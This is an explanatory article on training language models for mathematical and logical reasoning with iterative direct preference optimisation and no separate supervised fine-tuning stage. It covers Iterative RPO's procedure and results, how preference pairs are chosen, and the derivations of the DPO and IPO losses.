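# Iterative preference optimisation for reasoning without a supervised fine-tuning stage

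## What is this method, and what does "without supervised fine-tuning" mean?

Iterative preference optimisation trains a language model on its own attempts at a set of problems. The model generates several responses to each problem, a program or another model sorts them into better and worse, and a training step raises the probability of the better ones relative to the worse ones. The updated model then generates the responses for the next round. Researchers first used the method to make models more generally helpful, and later to improve reasoning in mathematics and logic, where a program can check the final answer.

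People often describe the method as working "without supervised fine-tuning", a training stage that came first in most earlier recipes. The phrase has at least three meanings, and a result that holds under one may not hold under another.

The loop belongs to a family of techniques called self-improvement. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define the term as repeated improvement without ongoing human annotation, but allow outside help such as an answer-checking program. In versions that use an answer key, people still supply the standard for judging the model's responses. That standard seems to matter a great deal. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, conclude that training on self-generated data works where answers are checkable, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they are not.

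### From predicting text to solving a problem

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. In pretraining, developers adjust the model on a very large body of text until it predicts the next token well. The resulting base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both patterns occur in its training data. To get an instruct model, which follows instructions, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they train the model to reproduce example responses token by token. Researchers also call the model in training the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

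*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reprints a school word problem with its solution. Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. How many did she sell altogether? She sold 24 in May, and 48 plus 24 makes 72. A model that writes out these steps before its answer has produced a chain of thought. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that the steps improved accuracy when they fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on problems of this kind. Accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when they trained the model to give only the final answer.

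Suppose a model samples eight responses to Natalia's problem, drawing each token at random according to its probability. Four responses end in 72. Three end in 24, because they leave out April, and one ends in 144, because it doubles the April figure instead of halving it. A verifier, a program that compares the final answer with the known one, marks four right and four wrong. Any right response and any wrong one can form a preference pair, which consists of a winner and a loser for the same prompt.

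The verifier checks only the final answer, so a response that wrongly has Natalia selling 36 clips in each month still counts as right because it ends in 72. Cobbe and colleagues warned of such false positives in their own labels. (They use "verifier" differently, for a trained model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct.) Where no answer key exists, a model called a judge can rate the responses instead.

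The score also depends on how the answer is chosen. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which produces a single response. That response may well end in 24 even if 72 is the most common answer among the samples. Majority voting samples many responses and takes the most common final answer, here 72. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this technique as a replacement for greedy decoding. Pass@k is an even more lenient measure, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@8 counts a problem as solved even if seven of the eight responses are wrong.

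These differences can be as large as the effect of training. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-70B-Chat, an instruct model from Meta, before training it further. It solved 55.6% of one set of school problems with greedy decoding and 70.7% with a majority vote over 32 samples. Comparing a trained model's majority vote with an untrained model's greedy answer would wrongly attribute that 15-point difference to training.

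### The usual order of training, and the case for an SFT stage

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard recipe after pretraining. Developers first fine-tune the base model on good example responses, which produces the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. They have this model write pairs of responses, ask people which one is better, and train a separate reward model to predict those choices. They then use reinforcement learning to push the policy towards responses with a high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the SFT model, called the reference model.

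One reason to put SFT first is that it teaches the model where to put its answer and when to stop. A verifier that looks for a number after the words "Final answer" will reject a correct solution if the model states 72 mid-sentence and then keeps writing. A prompt can partly replace this training. Pang and colleagues got usable answers to school problems with a plain instruction, but for harder competition problems they had to add four worked examples to the prompt to get Llama-2-70B-Chat to format its answers properly.

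A more important reason is that the model must be able to produce good responses. If all eight attempts at Natalia's problem are wrong, there is no winner to form a pair with, and the model learns nothing from the problem in that round. SFT on correct solutions makes a first success more likely. Cobbe and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned on the training set for two passes, enough for the model to learn the basic skills, before sampling 100 solutions per problem.

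They stopped at two passes because more did harm. Accuracy on a single guess kept rising more or less steadily with further passes, but the share of problems solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then fell sharply. The model had grown overconfident, and its samples covered fewer distinct solutions. This is a reason to avoid a long SFT stage in a preference loop, which needs varied samples to find both a winner and a loser. If the starting model already solves a fair share of the problems, SFT may do more harm than good.

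There is also a technical reason for SFT, specific to direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss that most of these loops use. DPO trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and measures changes in probability against a reference model. Rafailov and colleagues therefore want the reference to resemble the model that wrote the responses. They use the SFT model if they have it; otherwise, they train a model to reproduce the preferred responses, which is also SFT. This reason is much weaker in an iterative loop, because the current policy writes the responses and a frozen copy of it can serve as the reference for that round.

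### Three meanings of "without SFT"

On the strictest reading, "without supervised fine-tuning" means that training starts from a base model, with no separate stage of training on example responses. The model therefore has to learn both format and reasoning in the preference loop, unless the prompt supplies the format.

In a looser sense, the phrase means that researchers start from an instruct model and add no further SFT for the task. The model's developer has already trained it with SFT, quite possibly on mathematics among other things. Success in this setting shows that another supervised stage is unnecessary, but it is little evidence of whether a model could learn to reason without any SFT.

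"Without supervised fine-tuning" can also describe a method that drops the separate SFT stage but adds a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term to the loss. This term raises the probability of the winner. DPO alone rewards a wider gap between winner and loser, and that gap can grow even when the winner's probability falls. The NLL term on its own is equivalent to SFT on the winners, so a loop that includes it still does supervised learning in every round, alongside the preference training.

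Papers mix these meanings, sometimes under misleading labels. Pang and colleagues list their starting point as "Base LLM", but in their experiments it is Llama-2-70B-Chat, an instruct model. They skip a separate SFT stage for the task but still benefit from SFT through Meta's earlier training and through the NLL term in their loss. Other teams run an SFT warm-up, a short supervised stage before the loop begins. Their results fall outside all three meanings but are useful comparisons. Each result below therefore carries a label for its starting point, with any warm-up or NLL term noted where it matters.

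### Where the method came from

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built an earlier version of this loop, *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), which used repeated SFT instead of preference optimisation. They gave a model a handful of worked examples in the prompt, had it write a chain of thought and an answer for every training problem, and kept only the responses with the right answer. They fine-tuned on those and repeated the process, using the improved model to write the next responses. To limit overfitting, each round of fine-tuning restarted from the original pretrained model. For problems the model failed, they also tried what they called rationalisation, in which they revealed the answer, had the model write a justification, and trained on that justification as if there had been no hint.

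They started with GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters. Its accuracy on school word problems rose from 3.1% to 10.7%, against 5.8% for a copy fine-tuned to give answers directly. Rationalisation contributed little there, since the loop reached 10.1% without it. Accuracy rose far more on a multiple-choice test of common sense, from 36.6% to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about thirty times the size. So in 2022 a base model could be trained in such a loop with a few examples in the prompt instead of format training. The model had to be good enough to begin with, though, and the loop failed even on addition with GPT-2, an older and smaller model.

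STaR is inefficient because it discards wrong responses. In Natalia's case, the three attempts that leave out April would have no effect on training, although they show the mistake to avoid. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more freely to collect more correct answers, but this let in more answers that were correct despite bad reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

Preference training can use incorrect responses, but before 2023 it usually meant reinforcement learning with several models running at once. DPO requires less computation because it needs no reward model and no sampling during training, only a fixed set of preference pairs and a loss about as simple as an ordinary classifier's. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, but not on mathematics. An iterative version samples responses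 again, but only at the start of each round.

Several such versions appeared in 2023 and 2024. Some scored fresh responses with a reward model. Self-Rewarding Language Models had the policy judge its own responses, and SPIN took a human-written response as the winner and the model's own as the loser. According to Pang and colleagues, these methods did well on general instruction following but brought only moderate gains, and sometimes losses, on standard reasoning tests. Their assessment calls for some caution because they were proposing a new method, but they were also partly criticising their own work, since five of the six had worked on Self-Rewarding Language Models. Their new method, Iterative RPO, returned to STaR's use of an answer key, this time to build preference pairs.

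### The problem sets

Four sets of problems recur in this work. GSM8K, which includes the problem about Natalia's clips, has about 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues, who created it, think a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every one. MATH, introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), has 12,500 high-school competition problems at five levels of difficulty. Each final answer is in a marked box so that a program can check it. Many researchers test on MATH-500, a sample of 500 of these problems. AIME is an American invitational competition for strong high-school students. Each paper has 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

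Knights and Knaves puzzles are logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In an example from *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. The only consistent solution is that Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. A program can generate any number of these puzzles and make them harder by adding people. They also require no mathematical knowledge, which is why *Warm Up Before You Train* (2025) uses them to study reasoning on its own.

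The mathematics benchmarks no longer separate the strongest models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score near its ceiling and the differences between them fall within statistical noise. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they examined. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) describes GSM8K as a "saturated legacy benchmark". Vals AI's *MATH 500* leaderboard closed to new models with a top score of 96.4%, and its *AIME* leaderboard closed with a top score of 98.1%.

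Small and older models still have room to improve. On the same two leaderboards, Llama 3.1 8B, an instruct model, solved 44.4% of MATH-500, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 solved 16.0% of AIME, so both benchmarks can still measure the effect of a round of training on such models. However, MATH has been public for years, and Vals AI says its test problems may have been in models' pretraining data. AIME has only 30 questions a year, across two papers, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. Vals AI ran every model eight times on each year's questions to make the average more stable.

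## What happens in one round of training?

Iterative RPO is the founding example of the loop for reasoning tasks, and its procedure is easy to follow, but its scores are now dated. Llama-2-70B-Chat solved 81.6% of GSM8K after four rounds. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning*, measured 95.9% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model less than half the size, before they trained it further.

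### The steps

Each round takes the current model and a set of problems with known answers through four steps.

1. The current model writes N responses to every problem, each with a chain of thought followed by a final answer.
2. A verifier compares each final answer with the known one. The response gets a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
3. For each problem, a program splits the responses into a winning set (reward 1) and a losing set (reward 0), then forms K pairs with one response from each set. It skips the problem if either set is empty.
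4. A copy of the current model trains on all the pairs, while a second, frozen copy serves as the reference model. The trained copy becomes the current model for the next round.

The program forms pairs by going down both sets in parallel, returning to the top of a set when it reaches the end. If a problem has 25 right responses and 5 wrong ones, and K is 10, the ten pairs contain ten different winners, but each loser appears twice. If only one of the 30 responses is wrong, it is the loser in all ten pairs.

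Each round starts with the model from the previous round and uses the same problems. It trains only on new pairs, although Pang and colleagues suggest that reusing earlier pairs might help. The reference model also changes every round, so the DPO loss keeps each model close to its immediate predecessor but doesn't directly constrain it to stay close to the original.

The pairs are fully on-policy only at the first training step of a round, because training then moves the policy away from the model that generated the responses. The next round samples new responses from the updated policy, so the data is on-policy again at the start of that round.

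### The settings for GSM8K

Pang and colleagues used only the roughly 7,500 GSM8K training problems. They started directly from Llama-2-70B-Chat because an extra SFT stage did not raise the first-round score. With N set to 30, the model wrote about 225,000 responses a round. With K set to 10, the problems could have supplied up to 75,000 pairs, but the researchers used 55,000 to 60,000. They dropped problems with no wrong response, removed examples that were too long, and randomly selected about 60,000 pairs if more remained. This cap kept the amount of data roughly constant, so that it would not affect comparisons between rounds.

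At a sampling temperature of 1, the model draws each token according to its own probabilities. Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer, and raising it makes them more common. If the model assigns 90% to one token and 10% to another, the second comes up about 6% of the time at a temperature of 0.8 and about 16% of the time at 1.3. Pang and colleagues used 0.8 in the first two rounds and 1.3 in the last two, hoping that the improved model would still make enough mistakes to supply losing answers.

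They also added the human-written solution from the dataset to the winning set, so that the set was never empty. This means the model does not learn only from its own attempts. When all 30 responses to a problem are wrong, the human solution is the winner in all ten pairs for that problem. Because of the NLL term, the method then includes ordinary SFT on human solutions for the hardest problems.

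Each round ran for at most 5,000 steps of 16 pairs, which is less than one and a half passes through the data. To decide when to stop, the team held out 1,000 training examples, found the step at which the model did best on them, and then trained again for that many steps with those examples included. According to the conference version by Pang and colleagues, the team tuned the other settings only in the first round and kept them for the rest. Training used 64 A100 graphics processors, and sampling used eight older V100s.

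### Accuracy by round

Pang and colleagues ran the same procedure, with small changes, on MATH and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved with a single response.

| Benchmark | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 | not run |
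| MATH | 12.5 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 20.8 | not run |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, which supplied 67% of the total gain on GSM8K, 79% on ARC-Challenge and 63% on MATH. The fourth round on GSM8K added half a percentage point, or about seven of the 1,319 test problems. Pang and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost of training a 70-billion-parameter model, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance. They think the shrinking gains point to a limit on what the model can learn from a fixed set of problems.

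The ARC-Challenge result is in one way the more surprising, because accuracy rose even though some of the winners must have contained poor reasoning. Each question has about four options, so a model that guesses picks the right letter about a quarter of the time. The dataset also has no human-written reasoning to fall back on, so a question dropped out if none of the 30 responses was correct. The rise in accuracy suggests that the loop can tolerate a fair number of bad winners.

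A second round adds more pairs and uses a better model to generate them. To measure the effect of the extra pairs alone, Pang and colleagues ran a single round on GSM8K with twice as many pairs, built from newly sampled responses rather than duplicates. That model reached 74.8%, compared with 73.1% for the ordinary first round and 78.0% after two rounds. Extra data from the original model therefore accounts for perhaps 1.7 points of the 4.9 gained in the second round, and most of the rest probably comes from updating the model before sampling again. The test doesn't show why updating helps, because a new round changes both the responses and the reference model, and nobody ran a second round on the old pairs to separate the two effects.

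Training on losers as well as winners improved accuracy on GSM8K. SFT on the winners alone, which is equivalent to the first round of STaR, reached 65.2%, or 66.9% with twice the data. One round of Iterative RPO, which paired the same winners with losers, reached 73.1%, though this advantage also depends on the NLL term. SFT on the human-written solutions reached 63.5%.

Training on the losers helped much less on harder problems. One round of Iterative RPO beat SFT on the winners by 5.0 points on ARC-Challenge, but by only 0.9 points on MATH (17.7% against 16.8%). On MATH, imitating correct solutions produced most of the first-round gain. These comparisons all stop after one round of STaR, so they don't show how much STaR would have improved if the team had repeated it too.

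### Which problems produce pairs

A problem contributes to training only if the model gets it right at least once and wrong at least once. Suppose the model solves a certain problem with probability p on each independent attempt. All N responses are right with probability p^N, and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. Every other outcome gives at least one winner and one loser, so the probability of a usable group is:

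1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

| Pass rate p | N = 2 | N = 8 | N = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 or 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.83 | over 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

If the model solves a problem one time in five, two samples give a usable group 32% of the time and eight samples 83% of the time. If it solves the problem one time in fifty, eight samples give a usable group only 15% of the time. Swapping the success and failure rates leaves these percentages unchanged, so a problem the model almost always solves gives usable groups as rarely as one it almost never solves.

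This is why each round tends to produce fewer pairs as the model improves. If a problem's pass rate rises from 0.8 to 0.98 over a few rounds, its chance of producing a pair from eight samples falls from 83% to 15%. On ARC, where Pang and colleagues asked for 20 pairs per question, the total fell from about 20,000 pairs in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because more and more questions had no wrong responses. If every usable question gave its full 20 pairs, about 1,000 of the 7,700 training questions were usable in the first round and 250 in the third. The training set included ARC's easy questions as well as its challenge questions, and many of the easy ones probably had a pass rate close to 1 from the beginning.

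Average accuracy is a poor guide to how many pairs a problem set will produce. If a model with 50% average accuracy solves every problem half the time, eight samples per problem would yield pairs for nearly all of them. But if it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, there would be no pairs.

Hard problems can replace the easy ones that drop out. If training on other problems raises the pass rate on a hard one from 0.02 to 0.1, its chance of being usable with eight samples rises from 15% to 57%. A set with a wide range of difficulty should therefore last for more rounds than a set of easy problems. The model still has to solve the hard problems occasionally, unless someone supplies a correct solution.

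The simplest remedy is to sample more. At a pass rate of 0.02, going from 8 responses to 30 triples the yield but takes nearly four times the computation, and a large N can also make repeated rounds less stable. Another remedy is to raise the temperature, as Pang and colleagues did. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) raised it from 0.7 to 1.0 and then 1.2 over successive rounds to keep the responses varied. This has limits too. Pang and colleagues' ARC pairs fell to 5,000 in a round already sampled at 1.3, and some mistakes made at a high temperature may be random slips that the model would seldom make at its normal setting.

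### Choosing which responses to pair

Most usable problems have more than one possible pair. With four right and four wrong responses to the problem about Natalia's clips, there are 16. Pang and colleagues paired responses in the order they came, which amounts to a random choice within each set. Other researchers choose pairs deliberately, usually with a reward model that scores each response. An outcome reward model scores the whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step.

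Pairing a right response with a near miss gives more specific information about a mistake. The responses that end in 24, for example, lack only the final addition, so pairing one of them with a right response isolates that step. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one gives the clearest contrast, but the two may differ in so many ways that the pair gives little information about any particular mistake.

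Tu and colleagues compared these rules over one round with Qwen2.5-7B, whose average test score was 56.7 before training. Training on random pairs of right and wrong responses raised the score to 63.0. Pairing the best response with the worst gave 62.2 with an outcome reward model and 62.8 with a process reward model. Using high-scoring wrong answers as the rejected responses gave the highest average, 64.0. The four rules differed by less than two points, while even the weakest improved on the starting model by 5.5. In this experiment, separating right from wrong responses mattered much more than which pairs the researchers picked.

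*Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search* (2024) found a larger effect for near misses. The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after an SFT warm-up on 10,000 solutions from a stronger model. The researchers took one pair per problem, to keep the data varied and avoid overfitting, and matched the highest-scoring correct response with the highest-scoring incorrect one. On 500 MATH problems, the model reached 58.3% after one round and 58.5% after two, compared with 54.4% and 53.4% with random pairs.

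The warm-up alone had produced about 54.7%, so the random pairs added nothing on those problems, whereas they added more than six points for Tu and colleagues. It isn't clear why the results differ. The advantage of choosing by score also varied between tests. It was under one point on two of the other three benchmarks in both rounds, and the first-round difference on MATH was about 20 problems. Both studies support using plausible wrong answers as losers, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

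More elaborate ways of selecting pairs may not justify the extra computing time. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that first picks the prompts on which the model is most uncertain, then the pairs of responses to them with the largest difference in implicit reward, a score that DPO derives from the policy's own probabilities. The method had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some collapses in Gemma-2B, the weakest model for this purpose, whose general abilities fell sharply in some runs with random pairs.

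These experiments covered helpfulness, harmlessness and instruction following, using models of up to 7 billion parameters that had already undergone SFT. The results may not carry over to mathematics, where an answer key makes it much clearer which response in a pair is better. Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from the current model are already so informative that careful selection adds little. If they are right, the same could be true of mathematics, and anyone proposing a new selection rule should at least compare it with random pairs.

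Preference pairs can also be chosen by length. Yang and colleagues developed Thinking-Optimal Scaling (TOPS), a method that aims to have the model use only as many tokens as a problem needs. They had found that long chains of thought contained more mistaken attempts than short ones, and that training on the long ones could lower accuracy, especially on easy problems. In the preference stage, they sampled eight responses per problem and paired the shortest correct one with the longest incorrect one.

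If the winner under this rule is always shorter than the loser, the model can reduce its loss just by writing less, whether or not its reasoning improves. The researchers therefore added a second kind of pair. They also used the shortest wrong response as a loser whenever it was shorter than the shortest correct one, so that the winner would not always be the shorter response.

The experiment started from Qwen2.5-32B-TOPS, a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already trained with SFT on about 26,000 solutions, most of them the shortest correct answers from an earlier stage. It therefore doesn't meet any of the three meanings of "without SFT". The next table compares this starting model with the results of two kinds of further training, DPO on the pairs and SFT on the shortest correct responses alone. Each cell gives accuracy, then the average number of tokens per response.

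| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 95.8%, 412 | 91.5%, 1,883 | 43.3%, 7,260 |
| After DPO | 95.8%, 385 | 91.6%, 1,732 | 46.0%, 6,427 |
| After further SFT | 95.5%, 366 | 90.8%, 1,701 | 44.0%, 6,612 |

DPO shortened the responses by 7% on GSM8K, 8% on MATH-500 and 11% on AIME, without loss of accuracy. Further SFT also shortened them, but accuracy fell slightly on the two easier benchmarks. The largest gain in accuracy was 2.7 points on AIME after DPO, but this is less than one extra problem out of 30, averaged over five runs.

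Yang and colleagues did not run the preference stage with random pairs, so the length rule may not account for all of the saving in tokens. They did make that comparison for the earlier SFT stage, where training on the shortest correct responses gave 91.5% on MATH-500, compared with 90.2% for randomly chosen correct ones. The model trained on random choices also used 42% more tokens. Choosing short winners therefore seems to help by itself, but whether long losers add anything remains untested.

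## How do the losses relate to direct preference optimisation?

Each round trains the policy on its pairs with a loss that falls as the policy comes to favour winners over losers. Most reasoning loops use the DPO loss or a close relative. DPO has the same goal as reinforcement learning with a reward model, but its derivation uses algebra to eliminate the reward model. One assumption in that derivation fails when a verifier supplies the labels.

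### From a reward to the best policy

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes the response y, π_ref(y) the probability under the reference model, and r(y) the reward. The goal is the policy that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The positive number β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty: a learned reward model is accurate only on the kinds of response it has seen, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-reward response. A verifier can check an unfamiliar solution as easily as a familiar one, so in reasoning loops the penalty mainly guards against collapse.

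Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one. Maximising the expression is the same as minimising the average of

log π(y) − log[π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)]

The part in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z, makes it one. The average then equals the KL divergence between π and this new distribution, minus log Z, which does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

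π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Suppose a right response earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the reference model solves the problem about Natalia's clips half the time. With β = 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a right response by e (about 2.7), which raises accuracy to 73%. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so the best policy almost never fails. In both cases, the right responses keep their relative probabilities from the reference model.

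### From preferences to a loss

This formula is hard to use directly, because Z is a sum over every response the model could write. DPO gets round the problem by solving for the reward instead:

r(y) = β log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, then links rewards to preferences. It gives the probability that response w beats response l as

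σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred over the other. An advantage of one point raises that chance to 73%, and an advantage of five points raises it to 99.3%. Only the difference in reward matters, so β log Z cancels because it is the same for every response to a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best policy, so nothing is lost by dropping the term.

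What remains depends only on the probabilities that the two models assign to the two responses. With the policy in training in place of π_opt, the useful quantity is the gap

g = log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))

which measures how far training has moved the winner up relative to the loser. The DPO loss for one pair is

−log σ(βg)

The direct preference optimisation loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the observed preference. Minimising it over all the pairs is ordinary classification, with β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as an implicit reward.

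### One pair and its gradient

Log-probabilities here are in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm, so a rise of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the gap is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693.

Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training raises the winner's log-probability by 2 nats and lowers the loser's by 3. The gap g is then 5 nats, the margin βg is 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.474. The winner becomes about seven times as likely as before, and the loser about a twentieth as likely. If the winner is 100 tokens long, though, a rise of 2 nats increases the probability of each token by only about 2% on average.

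The gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is

−β × σ(−βg) × [∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l)]

where ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to the model's parameters. Training steps in the opposite direction, which pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down with equal force. The two responses share the same parameters, however, so the winner's probability can still fall. The factor σ(−βg) is a weight, and it is largest for pairs that the implicit reward puts in the wrong order.

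| Gap g (nats) | Margin βg at β = 0.1 | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A pair that training has already separated by 50 nats has almost no further effect on the model, while a pair that has moved 5 nats in the wrong direction has more effect than a new one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

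"Wrong order" here means wrong relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference gives the loser a log-probability 8 nats higher than the winner's. A gap of 5 nats then gives the same loss of 0.474 as before, although the loser is still 3 nats more likely than the winner. Such pairs are common in practice. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that, after DPO training on chat data, the winner had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

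### What changes in a loop

The loss keeps the same form in every round. Each round starts training from the previous round's model and also uses that model as the reference, so every pair begins with a gap of zero and a weight of one half, even if an earlier round already pushed similar responses far apart.

The pairs also come from the reference model itself, which removes the mismatch that Rafailov and colleagues used SFT to reduce. But the match is imperfect when researchers add outside solutions. Pang and colleagues added human-written solutions for GSM8K, for example, and the reference model may assign these a much lower probability than its own attempts.

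Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, treat both features of the loop as adjustable. In their mathematical model, the policy learned in one round can supply all or part of the next round's samples, and the reference model can move all or part of the way towards that policy. Reasoning loops usually draw all the samples from the new policy and also use it as the next reference model.

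### Why right-or-wrong labels cause trouble

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the response with the lower reward is sometimes preferred. If human raters prefer one summary to another 73% of the time, a reward difference of one point matches that rate, so training has a definite target. When a verifier labels the pairs, the right answer is always preferred to the wrong one, and the model can match that only with an infinite reward difference.

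On such pairs, the DPO loss therefore keeps falling towards zero as the gap grows, but never reaches it. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in the limit, the policy gives the loser a probability of zero, whatever the strength of the KL penalty, β. With a larger β, a smaller gap gives the same loss. A loss of 0.01 requires a gap of 46 nats at β = 0.1 and 4.6 nats at β = 1.

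With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, the best policy raises the log-odds of the right response over the wrong one by 10 nats relative to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the right response would win only 73% of the time with these rewards, but in the verifier's labels it always wins. DPO therefore fits a different reward from the one the verifier gave. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO has the same best policy as fitting a reward model and then optimising against it, even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Their proof requires the loss to have a minimum, which it doesn't when the right response always wins.

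Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object to the derivation more broadly in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, arguing that DPO's target is not the policy described in the original paper.

Human preferences can cause the same problem when data is scarce. If 80% of raters would prefer one response but only one rater sees the pair, the recorded preference is 100% one way or the other. Azar and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model gives some protection, because in practice it never fits such labels perfectly and its rewards stay finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

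Driving wrong answers towards a probability of zero can do harm because the loss acts on whole responses. An attempt at Natalia's problem that ends in 24 contains a correct calculation of the May sales, and the loss lowers the probability of those tokens along with the mistake. The loss also acts on the verifier's errors, so a response that reaches 72 by bad reasoning becomes an absolute winner over one that only makes a slip in arithmetic.

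In practice, training stops while the gap is still finite. The weight shrinks as the gap widens, which slows further movement, and the learning rate and number of steps determine how far the policy gets. β therefore still matters, because it sets how quickly the weight shrinks. At β = 1 the weight falls to 0.7% once the gap reaches 5 nats, while at β = 0.1 the gap must reach 50 nats. Pang and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 1 and settled on 0.1 for GSM8K, with a learning rate of 0.0000007. They chose when to stop by held-out accuracy, not by whether the loss had reached a minimum.

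### A finite target: identity preference optimisation

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) to fix this. They show that, when the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO in effect maximises the average log-odds of winning, log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability that a response is preferred. Log-odds rise faster as q approaches 100%. Raising q from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, so a finite penalty can't offset them.

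IPO maximises q itself, which can never exceed 1, minus a KL penalty of strength τ. (The name comes from the identity function, which leaves q as it is.) The resulting loss for one pair is

(g − 1/(2τ))²

IPO regresses the gap between the two responses to a fixed target. If τ is 0.1, the target is 5 nats. The pair above, with the winner up 2 and the loser down 3, has already met it, so its IPO loss is zero and it has no further effect on training, while its DPO loss is still 0.474. If the gap grows to 8 nats, the IPO loss rises to 9 and training narrows it again.

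For right-or-wrong labels, this gives the finite answer from the start of the derivation again. All the pairs meet their target at once if the log-probability of every right response rises by 1/(2τ) nats relative to every wrong one. The resulting policy is exactly the one that maximises accuracy minus a KL penalty, with β equal to 2τ. Su and colleagues derive a similar loss in a different way. They point out that preferences are useful when noise hides the true difference in reward, but that a model can fit the difference directly if it is known. With a verifier, the difference for a right-wrong pair is always 1, so their loss becomes (βg − 1)², which is the IPO loss up to a constant factor.

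Azar and colleagues tested the idea on a toy problem with three possible responses, a, b and c, and no language model. The data contained three comparisons, in which a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. DPO ended up choosing response a every time at every penalty strength they tried. With IPO, a strong penalty kept the policy close to the reference model, which gave the three responses equal probability. The experiment confirms the mathematics, but its policy had only three adjustable numbers, so it gives little indication of how soon the problem would appear in a model with billions.

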